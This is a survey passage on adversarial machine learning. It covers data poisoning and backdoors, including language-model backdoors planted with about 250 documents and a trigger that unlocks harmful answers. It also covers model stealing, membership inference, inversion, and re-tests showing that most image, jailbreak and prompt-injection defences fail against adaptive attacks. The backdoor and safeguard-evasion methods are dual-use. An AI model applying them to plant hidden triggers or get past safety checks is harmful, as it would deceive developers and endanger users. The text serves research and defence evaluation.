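Someone checking the training data might notice a 7 labelled "1", so Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, looked for poisoned images whose labels a careful person would accept as correct. In their example, a retailer wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer can't alter that email, but can send innocent-looking messages to people whose mail ends up in the training data.

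For images, the attacker chooses a target $t$ that the model should get wrong, such as a particular fish, and a base image $b$ from the category it should be mistaken for, such as a dog. The attacker then looks for the image $x$ that minimises

$$\|f(x)-f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|_2^2$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of numbers that the network's second-to-last layer computes from the image. The second term keeps the poisoned image looking like the dog, so people label it "dog". The first term gives it nearly the same internal numbers as the fish. A network that learns to call the poisoned image a dog will then tend to call the fish a dog as well. This is a shortcut, because the attacker never calculates the outcome of training.

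In the first experiment, the victim took a network already trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer to distinguish dogs from fish. With one poisoned image among 1,801 training images, the attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target. Overall test accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points, so the victim would be unlikely to notice. But the task was easy to poison. Shafahi and colleagues explain that the last layer had 2,048 weights, more than the number of training images, so it could fit every image, including the poisoned one.

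A single poisoned image failed when the victim retrained every layer, because retraining changed the earlier layers until the network no longer produced similar internal values for the poison and the target. Shafahi and colleagues then blended a faint copy of the target into 50 different base images, equal to 0.1% of the standard CIFAR-10 training set. With this method, a small CIFAR-10 network misclassified a bird as a dog about 60% of the time.

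In both experiments the attacker knew the network's parameters. This is plausible when the victim starts from a published network, as many developers do. Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, removed the need for this knowledge by making poisoned images that work against networks the attacker does not know. *MetaPoison* reports success even when the victim trains a network from scratch.

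### Backdoors from a dishonest trainer

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered an attacker with far more control. Many companies pay someone else to train their networks or download trained ones. A dishonest trainer can copy some of the training images, add a trigger to the copies, mislabel them and train on everything together. The customer can test the finished network but doesn't know the trigger.

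On MNIST, the trigger was one bright pixel in a corner that is normally dark. For every pair of digits, the network classified at least 99.9% of the marked images as the digit the attacker had chosen, while its error rate on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. The attack worked when marked images made up 10% of the training data. That is a hundred times the share in the CIFAR-10 experiment above, but a trainer who controls the whole process has little reason to keep the share low.

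The researchers then planted backdoors in a detector for American road signs, using triggers about the size of a sticky note. The table gives the results as percentages.

| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb picture | Flower picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ordinary signs classified correctly | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Ordinary speed-limit signs classified correctly | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
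| Marked stop signs classified as speed limits | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

Gu and colleagues conclude that the backdoored networks would pass a customer's tests because their average accuracy is close to that of the honestly trained network. But the network with the bomb trigger was 12 percentage points less accurate on speed-limit signs. A customer who checked each category might notice this, though only if they had some idea of how well an honestly trained network would do. The researchers also stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign, and the backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, but they report only one such photograph.

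The backdoor still partly worked after a customer retrained the network's final layers on Swedish signs. Accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on marked ones. A network without the backdoor, retrained the same way, scored 72.7% on ordinary signs and 70.2% on marked ones. The abstract of *BadNets* gives an average drop in accuracy of 25%, which seems to refer to a version where the attacker had amplified the parts of the network that respond to the trigger. That version scored 45.1% on marked signs, but its accuracy on ordinary signs was also lower, at 68.3%.

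### How many documents it takes to poison a language model

Developers train large language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies of backdoors in this text assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of it, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more of it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage or the number of poisoned documents.

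The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight combinations, they trained three models with 100 poisoned documents, three with 250 and three with 500, making 72 models in all.

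A poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary document, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's text, a measure of how unpredictable it is, with and without the trigger. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

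The attack failed with 100 documents but worked on every model size with 250, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the largest model's training text would have to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Clean text therefore hardly diluted the poisoned examples, unlike in the spam-filter example. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean text. That can't be the whole explanation, because changing the amount of text for a model of fixed size also made little difference. Another reason may be that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so it doesn't teach the model to respond to the trigger differently. In the spam filter, every legitimate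 message pulls the average back.

Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, the researchers resumed training a model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed, although the attack needed more of them when each training batch contained a high proportion. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

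The main limitation is that no experiment followed a backdoor from web text through the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues say that earlier findings on whether backdoors survive safety training are inconclusive. They also tested only simple behaviours, and a backdoor that made an agent carry out a complicated task might need more poisoned examples. The results are good evidence against judging the risk by the percentage of training data that is poisoned, at least for models up to 13 billion parameters, but they don't show that 250 web pages would compromise a finished product.

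### Copying a model

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tried model extraction on online services that return a confidence value with each label. One common model, logistic regression, computes a linear score from its $n$ inputs and converts it into a confidence $p$ between 0 and 1. The attacker can reverse the conversion:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w\cdot x + b = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

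The attacker knows $x$ and $p$, so each answer gives one linear equation in the $n$ weights $w$ and the constant $b$. There are $n+1$ unknowns, so $n+1$ independent equations determine them all.

With two inputs, for example, the attacker could query (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and receive confidences of 0.269, 0.731 and 0.119, which convert to scores of −1, 1 and −2. The first score is $b$, the second is $w_1 + b$ and the third is $w_2 + b$, so $b$ is −1, $w_1$ is 2 and $w_2$ is −1. The queries have to be independent. If the third had been (2, 0), its score would have been 3, which the attacker could have predicted from the first two, and $w_2$ would have remained unknown. The confidences must also be exact, since rounded ones give only approximate weights. Extracting a model with 1,000 inputs takes 1,001 queries, regardless of how much data it was trained on.

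Tramèr and colleagues recovered all their two-category logistic models this way, with 41 queries on average. At Google's minimum price at the time, 50 cents per thousand queries, recovering even the largest model would have cost less than 10 cents. The equations for a neural network could not be solved directly, so the researchers fitted a copy to the answers by gradient descent. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, 1,112 queries gave a copy that agreed with the original on 98.17% of test inputs, and 11,125 queries raised this to 99.96%. If the service returned only labels, an attack could still reach more than 99% agreement but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

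These percentages measure agreement with the original model, so a good copy repeats its mistakes. The agreement that guessing would achieve depends on the model. If a model gives 90% of inputs the same label, a copy that always gives that label agrees with it 90% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues therefore also measured agreement on inputs drawn at random from the whole range of possible values. Their aim was much stricter than that of Papernot and colleagues, whose substitute for MetaMind's classifier only had to be good enough for making adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues had trained the models they copied on Amazon and BigML themselves, as stand-ins for a victim's.

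### Who was in the training data?

Membership inference can harm a person even when the attacker already has the whole record. If a model was trained on the records of patients with a certain disease, an attacker who learns that someone's record was in the training data also learns that the person has the disease.

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack that infers whether a record was in a model's training data. It works because models often respond differently to records they were trained on, for example with more confidence. The attacker trains several "shadow models" on similar data and, knowing which records each was trained on, uses their outputs to train a classifier that distinguishes training records from others. The attacker then queries the target model with the record in question and passes the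 target's output to the classifier.

The researchers tested equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing would be right half the time. On models trained with 10,000 shopping records, the median precision (the share of records labelled as members that really were members) was 94% for Google's service and 74% for Amazon's default setting. The attack also found nearly all the members. On a Google model trained with hospital records, precision was above 70% for half the categories.

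These figures may overstate how useful the attacks are to an attacker, because they come from tests with equal numbers of members and non-members. Suppose an attack finds every member and has a precision of 94% on such an even split. It then wrongly labels about 6.4% of non-members as members. If only 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 are members, the attack labels those 1,000 and about 6,300 others as members, so only about 14% of the people it labels as members really are. The attack is more dangerous when the attacker already has reason to suspect that a particular person is in the data.

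Some of the models also performed poorly on new data. The network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 categories, classified only 20% of new images correctly, and the attack's precision against it was at least 97%. Such a network has largely memorised its training images. This fault is called overfitting, and Shokri and colleagues identify it as a common cause of the leak, but not the only one.

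### Reconstructing private details

In model inversion, the attacker starts with less than a full record. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) describes an earlier attack on a model that recommended doses of the drug warfarin. The attacker knew a patient's dose and all the patient data the model used except a genetic marker. The attacker ran the model with each possible value of the marker and chose the one that best fitted the known dose, taking into account how common each value was.

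The same method did poorly on models built from lifestyle surveys. Almost 60% of the time, it would have wrongly indicated that a person had watched pornography in the past year. A new version also used the numbers of survey respondents behind each of the model's answers, counts that anyone could download with the model. It produced no false positives for people in the training data, but was much less precise for people outside it.

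The comparison with outsiders matters because some apparent leaks reflect general facts about the world. If a gene affects the right dose of a drug, a good model will help an attacker guess any patient's version of that gene, even if the patient never contributed data. Shokri and colleagues argue that nobody can prevent this kind of inference without making the model useless. The difference between what an attacker can infer about contributors and about outsiders is therefore a better measure of the risk of contributing data.

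For face recognition, the attacker needs only a person's name and a system that returns confidence values. The attacker starts from an arbitrary image and adjusts its pixels to raise the system's confidence that it shows that person. Fredrikson and colleagues asked online workers to use the reconstructed picture to pick the person out of a line-up. For the simplest of three models, the workers were right more than 80% of the time on average, and the most skilled almost 95%. The workers did worse on the other two models, but still much better than guessing.

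The method recovers a picture that is typical of a category according to the model, but not necessarily one from the training data. In face recognition, each category is one person, so the picture resembles that person. For a category such as "dog", the method probably would not reveal a particular dog. *The Secret Revealer*, which proposes a later attack on deep networks, says that earlier attempts on neural networks, even networks with simple designs, had not produced convincing results.

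An attacker can also copy the model first and then invert the copy. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that reconstructing all 40 faces in one system directly would take around 800,000 queries. They instead copied the system with 41,216 queries and reconstructed the faces from the copy on their own computer. The results looked the same.

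## Re-tests of published defences

Most of the models in these experiments had no special protection. Researchers meanwhile proposed many defences, and usually tested their own. Often, someone outside the original team then designed an attack for a particular defence, and most of its reported robustness disappeared. Defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner defeated in 2016, was an early example. Between 2017 and 2020, three studies re-tested batches of defences this way. They helped make adaptive attacks, which exploit knowledge of the defence they target, the standard way to test defences.

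### Ten detectors

Some researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples rather than classify them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such methods, taken from seven papers, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using their own Euclidean attack. They simulated an attacker who doesn't know that the detector exists, one who knows everything about it and, in some cases, one who knows its design but has to train a copy on different data.

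Six of the ten methods performed much worse than their papers had reported, even against the attacker who was unaware of them. Metzen and colleagues had trained a detector on the classifier's internal values, and it caught 99% of the examples made with simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images. Given a thousand images, ten of them adversarial, that detector would catch about eight of the ten and wrongly flag about 277 of the others. For this reason, Carlini and Wagner asked researchers to report both rates instead of a single accuracy figure.

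Grosse and colleagues had retrained a classifier with an extra category for adversarial examples. It flagged 98.5% of the digits altered by an attacker unaware of the defence. An attacker who knew about the defence succeeded every time by aiming for a chosen wrong digit, which also meant avoiding the extra category. The average change to the images grew only from 2.05 to 2.26. An attacker with only a copy of the detector, trained on the other half of the data, succeeded 98% of the time.

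One apparent property of adversarial examples was an artefact of the MNIST dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found that adversarial digits differ from real ones in the directions along which real digits vary least. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the image border, which is nearly always blank in MNIST but which attacks fill with faint marks. An attacker can leave those pixels unchanged, and on CIFAR-10 there was no detectable difference. A detection method from Feinman and colleagues relied on adversarial examples producing unusual internal values in the network, but on CIFAR-10 the adversarial version looked more typical than the original 80% of the time.

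The most successful detector, also from Feinman's group, switched off random parts of the network and checked whether the answer changed. The first informed attack on it failed. The detector still caught 60% of the examples, a result that on its own would have suggested a fairly good defence. Carlini and Wagner then realised that their loss function was unsuitable, replaced it with an average over several versions of the network with random parts switched off, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the changes had to be about five times larger than without the detector, but people still couldn't see them.

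Carlini and Wagner report that, against informed attackers, five methods gave no gain in robustness, three gave a slight gain, and two gave a gain only on simple images. Their abstract says that all ten can be defeated. An attack does exist for each, but they also describe the random-switching method as not completely broken. A later review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, reported the ten failures but misreported a recommendation. It warns that focusing only on white-box attacks is risky, whereas Carlini and Wagner asked the inventors of defences to show that white-box attacks fail.

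### Hiding the gradient

A defence can stop an attack without correcting the model's errors. Suppose the owner of the 1,000-input scorer from the worked example adds a step that rounds every input to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to an input almost never changes its rounded value, so the gradient of the score is zero almost everywhere. An attack that follows the gradient then has no direction to move in, so it fails.

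An attacker who knows about the rounding can replace it, only when computing the gradient, with a function that returns its input unchanged. That function has a slope of 1, so the gradient is again the list of weights, and the attacker moves each input by 0.02 in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight.

This works on the real scorer, which rounds its inputs. If the inputs are spread evenly between the rounding thresholds, a shift of 0.02 moves about one in five of them, or about 200, across a threshold. Each of those changes by 0.1 and lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Together they lower it by about 2.0, the same as without rounding, so a score of 1.5 falls to about −0.5. Rounding would help much only if most inputs were far from any threshold, as MNIST's nearly black-and-white pixels are.

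Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, gave this problem its name. Obfuscated gradients are gradients that the design of a defence makes useless to an attacker. If $g$ is a preprocessing step that leaves an image roughly as it was, and $f$ is the classifier behind it, their stand-in gives

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

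The attacker runs the image through the real preprocessing step, takes the classifier's gradient at the result, and uses it as the gradient for the original image. This gradient is approximate, so the attack may need more iterations. The attacker still has to use the real preprocessing step to compute the model's output. On two of the tested defences, attacks that used the approximation for the output as well worked much worse or not at all.

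Gradients can also become useless because the defence behaves randomly, so one measurement is a poor guide to the next. The attacker then averages over many runs, as in the work on road signs and 3D-printed objects. In other defences, a long chain of computations makes the gradient vanish or grow enormously, and the attacker has to restate the problem in different variables.

Athalye and colleagues list signs that a defence is only hiding the gradient. A single-step attack may do more damage than one that takes many small steps, or an attack built on a substitute model may work better than one with full access to the defended model. An attack may also fail even with no limit on how much it can change the image. Such an attack could replace the whole image, so the failure must be due to a flaw in the attack.

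### The defences accepted at ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues applied these ideas to papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. They examined all nine defences whose authors claimed robustness against a white-box attacker without proving it mathematically, including a detector that its authors had not proposed as a defence. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six completely and one partly.

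The table gives the share of images that each defended model classified correctly under attack, for the six defences where a direct comparison is possible. For most of them, the attack could change each pixel value by at most about 8/255. The limit was about half that for cascade training, and for the image-transformation defence it applied to the Euclidean size of the whole change.

| Defence | Images | Inventors' test | Re-test |
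|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding each pixel's brightness as a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Transforming the image, for example by rebuilding it from patches | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Randomly resizing and padding the image | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Redrawing the image with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 47% |
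| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

The researchers who proposed the resizing defence had considered an attack over more of the random choices but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Averaging over a sample of those choices was enough to defeat the defence. The pixel encoding's inventors had reported 80% accuracy when they combined it with adversarial training. In the re-test, accuracy fell to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves alone. The combined network had trained against a weak attack, so it hadn't learned to resist a strong one.

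The partial success was against a defence that replaces each MNIST digit with a similar one drawn by a generative model. The attack fooled it on 45% of digits. Athalye and colleagues argue that the idea behind the defence gives no protection, because the generator can draw adversarial digits too. However, the program searches imperfectly for the closest digit the generator can draw, and this made the attack less effective. They had reason to doubt the defence on the other 55% of digits, but they had not broken it there, and their closing claim to have circumvented seven of the nine defences omits this distinction.

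The study covered every paper that fitted its criteria, so it gives a real failure rate, at least for one conference in one year. The two methods that kept roughly the accuracy their inventors had claimed were both forms of adversarial training, which set it apart from the other defences. A stronger attack might still succeed on the remaining 47% of images, so the result does not prove that these methods are safe.

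### Rules for testing a defence

By early 2019, Carlini and colleagues could cite seventeen papers that had found the testing of earlier defences wrong or incomplete. Their first piece of advice in "On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" is that researchers who have spent months building a defence, and want it to work, should then try as hard as possible to break it.

Researchers tuned the well-known attacks and their usual settings against other defences, so a tester should ask why those attacks might fail on the defence being tested and change them accordingly. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who doesn't know the defence exists. Carlini and Wagner included that attacker in their work on detectors only to show that some methods failed even against it, and the 2019 paper says they regret not making this purpose explicit.

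A defender may keep some information secret, as cryptographers do with keys, but only if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out from queries. Random numbers drawn fresh for each input meet both conditions, but a fixed list of numbers added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

The attacker must also follow the rules. If the inventors claim robustness only to changes with a Euclidean length below 1.5, a longer change doesn't refute their claim, though it may still show that the defence is of little practical use.

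### Thirteen defences and better attacks

Researchers took up much of this advice. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that hardly any of the defences re-tested in 2017 had faced an adaptive attack from their inventors, compared with a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and circumvented every one. The abstract describes all thirteen as having attempted adaptive evaluations, but the detailed sections report that three included none.

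The CIFAR-10 results for seven of the defences are easy to compare. The perturbation budget was about 8/255, except for the group of networks trained to differ from one another, where it was 0.01.

| Defence | Accuracy under attack, inventors' test | Accuracy under attack, re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping only the strongest signals in each layer, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| A group of networks trained to differ from each other | 48.4% | 0% |
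| A group of networks whose answers form an error-correcting code | 57% | under 5% |
| A different loss function in training | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Blending the input with other images | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Deleting and restoring pixels, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| A set of adversarially trained detectors, one per category | 55% | 37% |

The network that keeps only the strongest signals is designed so that its output changes abruptly with the input, which makes the gradient at any single point useless to an attacker. The attackers recovered the overall slope by averaging gradients over 20,000 random changes to each image. The defence that blends images left accuracy close to the 42.5% that the same network achieved without it.

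The inventors of the group of differing networks had tested it with only ten steps of PGD. Tramèr and colleagues first used the same attack with steps three times larger, and accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250. Repeating the attack three times from different starting points brought accuracy to 7%, and adding a second kind of attack, also repeated, brought it to zero, so stopping at any of the earlier figures would have overstated the defence's robustness.

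In other cases a simple check would have raised doubts. The paper that proposed the error-correcting defence reported nearly 40% accuracy against attacks with a budget of 0.5. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with that budget can turn every pixel mid-grey, which makes all the images identical. A classifier has to give identical images the same label, so with ten equally common categories it can be right on no more than 10% of them. The high figure came from numerical problems in the code, including a logarithm that undid an exponential and ruined the gradient.

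Only the detectors trained for each category had looked convincing in advance. Tramèr and colleagues thought the detectors' inventors had "done everything right" and expected the defence to hold. But the inventors had tested it with a weak attack, whose loss function tried to fool every wrong category's detector when fooling one was enough. After correcting this, Tramèr and colleagues doubled the number of steps and tried ten starting points, but accuracy fell by only one more percentage point. They take this as a sign that 37% is close to the true value, but concede that any such estimate rests on experiments and proves nothing about untried attacks.

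These results are strong evidence about the individual defences, because the attackers published their code and the inventors of twelve of the thirteen confirmed that the attacks worked. But the thirteen failures can't be used to estimate how often defences fail in general, since Tramèr and colleagues picked papers that each illustrated a different idea. Carlini co-wrote all three re-tests and the 2019 rules, so much of this correction came from a small group.

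A successful attack on a defence shows that a reported number was wrong, but the idea behind the defence may still be worth something, as Tramèr and colleagues say themselves. They found that a network trained on images with deleted and restored pixels was slightly robust even without the rest of the defence. Under attack, its accuracy would not fall below 10%, although its inventors had trained it without adversarial examples.

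### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A skilled attack on each new defence takes time, and results from different attacks are hard to compare. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduced AutoAttack, a standard test that combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that the user doesn't need to tune. The others are FAB, an existing attack that complements them, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. The settings are the same for every model, so a researcher can't weaken the test by choosing poor ones.

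AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail on it. If two attacks each fool a model on 40% of images, either one alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%. But if they succeed on entirely different images, the model withstands both on only 20%. Averaging the two results, or reporting only the stronger attack, would still give 60%.

Tramèr and colleagues doubt that any automatic test can replace a hand-made attack, because for any fixed attack, somebody can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. AutoAttack's developers had tried it on four of the thirteen defences, and it only partly succeeded against two that the hand-made attacks broke completely. AutoAttack also doesn't apply directly to detectors.

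Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, made AutoAttack the basis of a public leaderboard, which grew to more than 120 evaluations. They invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack seems to overestimate a model's robustness. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that the leaderboard lists each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack alongside the best estimate from any attack so far.

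On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, a 2020 network classifies 60.04% of images correctly under attack and 88.25% without one. A 2019 network classifies 59.53% correctly under attack and 89.69% without one. CodeSOTA's *robustbench-cifar10-linf*, a table of results retrieved in April 2026, ranks a 2023 network first, with 71.07% under attack. The table lists only three networks, so others may do better, and it gives no accuracy on unaltered images.

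This is slow but substantial progress from the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured in 2017. The tests differ somewhat, but AutoAttack is probably the harder one, so easier testing is unlikely to explain the improvement. The 2023 network still fails on nearly three in ten tiny images when an attacker may change each pixel by up to eight brightness steps.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) questions the leaderboard as a guide to practice. It argues that AutoAttack's changes at this budget are unrealistically strong, since simple detectors catch nearly all of them, and do so even more easily in larger pictures. The experience with the ten detectors weakens this argument, because AutoAttack doesn't try to avoid detection, and detectors that catch such an attack have usually failed against one designed to evade them. The doubt about generalising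 from pictures 32 pixels wide is more serious, because results on MNIST had already misled researchers in much the same way.

*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reported that researchers were quickly adopting adaptive evaluation. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) says this stricter standard has greatly reduced the number of poor defences that attract attention, but gives no count. It also lists adversarial training among the few methods that keep any advantage under adaptive attack, which agrees with the re-tests, but it wrongly attributes the method to a 2019 paper by Tramèr and Boneh.

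### Defences for language models

Defences are harder to test when the model produces text. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the problems are less clearly defined for language models than they were for image classifiers. A test on CIFAR-10 has a correct label for every picture and a fixed limit on how much the attacker may change it. For a chatbot, researchers first have to decide which answers count as harmful, and an attacker may write almost any prompt. Two teams can therefore disagree about whether an attack succeeded. This is a position paper, and its warning that another decade of work may bring little progress is a forecast.

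In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using automated searches and people who looked for weaknesses by hand. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. As in earlier re-tests, attacks adapted to each defence did much better, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of them. Many of the original tests had used a fixed list of known attack prompts, which is like testing an image defence with an existing attack at its default settings.

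*AutoAdvExBench* (2025), by Carlini, Rando and colleagues, tests the claim that adaptive attacks need human skill by measuring whether language models can break published image defences on their own. One agent broke 75% of a set of simplified defences, written like homework exercises, but only 13% of those in researchers' original code. Another model broke 54% of the simplified defences and 21% of the originals. These results date from early 2025 and are a poor guide to what newer models can do. If such agents become reliable, researchers could use them to attack their own defences before publication.

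## Theory of why models can be fooled

*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz et al., 2018) suggests that many defences failed because their designers misunderstood why adversarial examples exist. By 2019 researchers had blamed the linearity of networks, the geometry of high-dimensional data, a shortage of training examples, a conflict between accuracy and robustness, and patterns in the data that people don't use. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they imply different remedies. More data would help if training examples are scarce, but would not remove a conflict between accuracy and robustness.

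### Too much linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks can be fooled because they behave too linearly, whereas early speculation had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. An ordinary digital image records only 256 levels of brightness, so a classifier should ignore any change smaller than one level. A linear classifier can't, because it adds up many tiny effects, as in the 1,000-input example. Engineers build deep networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, so deep networks should have the same weakness.

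The success of the one-step attack supports this view. So does the finding that radial basis function networks, which are strongly nonlinear, resist adversarial examples better. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption more directly. The networks it studied consist of many linear pieces, and it computed where these pieces meet along the line from an image to its adversarial version. The two images lay on different pieces, and the line between them crossed more pieces than a line in a random direction did. The paper says this falsifies the linear explanation. It refutes the strict version, but many pieces with similar slopes can still form a nearly linear function, and counting the pieces doesn't measure how much their slopes differ.

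Other results are harder to reconcile with the linearity explanation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) points out that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. According to *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), adversarial training can make a network more linear. A linear scorer is robust if its weights are small compared with its scores. Linearity therefore explains how small changes add up, but not why ordinary training produces networks that are so sensitive to them.

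### High-dimensional geometry

Gilmer and colleagues studied an artificial task with a known perfect answer. The two categories were points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it by moving points along the surface of their own sphere, so that the correct label could not change. On the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was on average 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

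In a high-dimensional space, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever direction one calls north. Even a small region of errors around the pole therefore extends almost to the equator, which brings it close to most points. If a model gets a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about

$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

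where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives 2.33 / 22.4, or about 0.10. An error rate of one in a million gives about 0.21. Reducing the errors by a factor of 10,000 only doubles the distance.

The limit applies to any model that makes errors, but not to a perfect one. A simpler network, designed to suit the task, learned the perfect solution when it had unlimited training data. When trained on a million examples, it made no errors on 20 million random points, but most of its 500 coefficients were wrong (325 in the text, 394 in a figure caption), so adversarial examples existed. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) claims that a different method needs only a modest amount of data to produce a classifier that is nearly perfect on the spheres,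 even under attack.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested whether geometry could explain the errors on MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits but was, on average, a Euclidean distance of 6.59 from a digit. For a real network with an error rate of 0.7%, that distance was only 1.3. A network about as accurate could therefore be roughly five times as robust under the same geometry, so something else must explain the difference.

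Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the geometric argument to images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Suppose a category's images have a probability density of at most $U$, and the classifier gives that category's label to no more than half of all possible images. A random image from the category is then either misclassified already, or becomes so after some change of Euclidean length $\epsilon$ or less, with probability at least

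$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

If the category were spread evenly over all possible images, $U$ would be 1, and a change of length 1 would be enough for 99.97% of its images. But nearly all those images would look like random noise. Suppose instead that the category were spread evenly over only the region where every value is between 0.25 and 0.75. For pictures of CIFAR-10 size, with 3,072 values, $U$ would be $2^{3072}$, and the formula would give no guarantee for changes shorter than about 18. A change of eight brightness steps in every value has a length of only 1.7. Photographs are probably much more concentrated than this, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so the theorem is of little use for the small changes researchers usually test.

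A high number of dimensions does not by itself make models easy to fool. Shafahi and colleagues considered enlarging MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that this doesn't change how robust the best possible classifier can be, provided the change allowed to the attacker grows in proportion to the picture. In their experiments, CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool than classifiers of enlarged digits with about the same number of pixel values, which suggests that the variety of the images matters more. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how change is measured.

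Some later papers were less careful, such as *Adversarial robustness via stochastic regularization of neural activation sensitivity* (2020), which says it is safe to assume that every classifier has adversarial examples. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) gives a reason to doubt this. A network may label a huge region of possible images "cat", while real cat pictures occupy a tiny part of it. If that part were far from the region's edge, the geometric argument would not apply to real pictures.

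### A shortage of data

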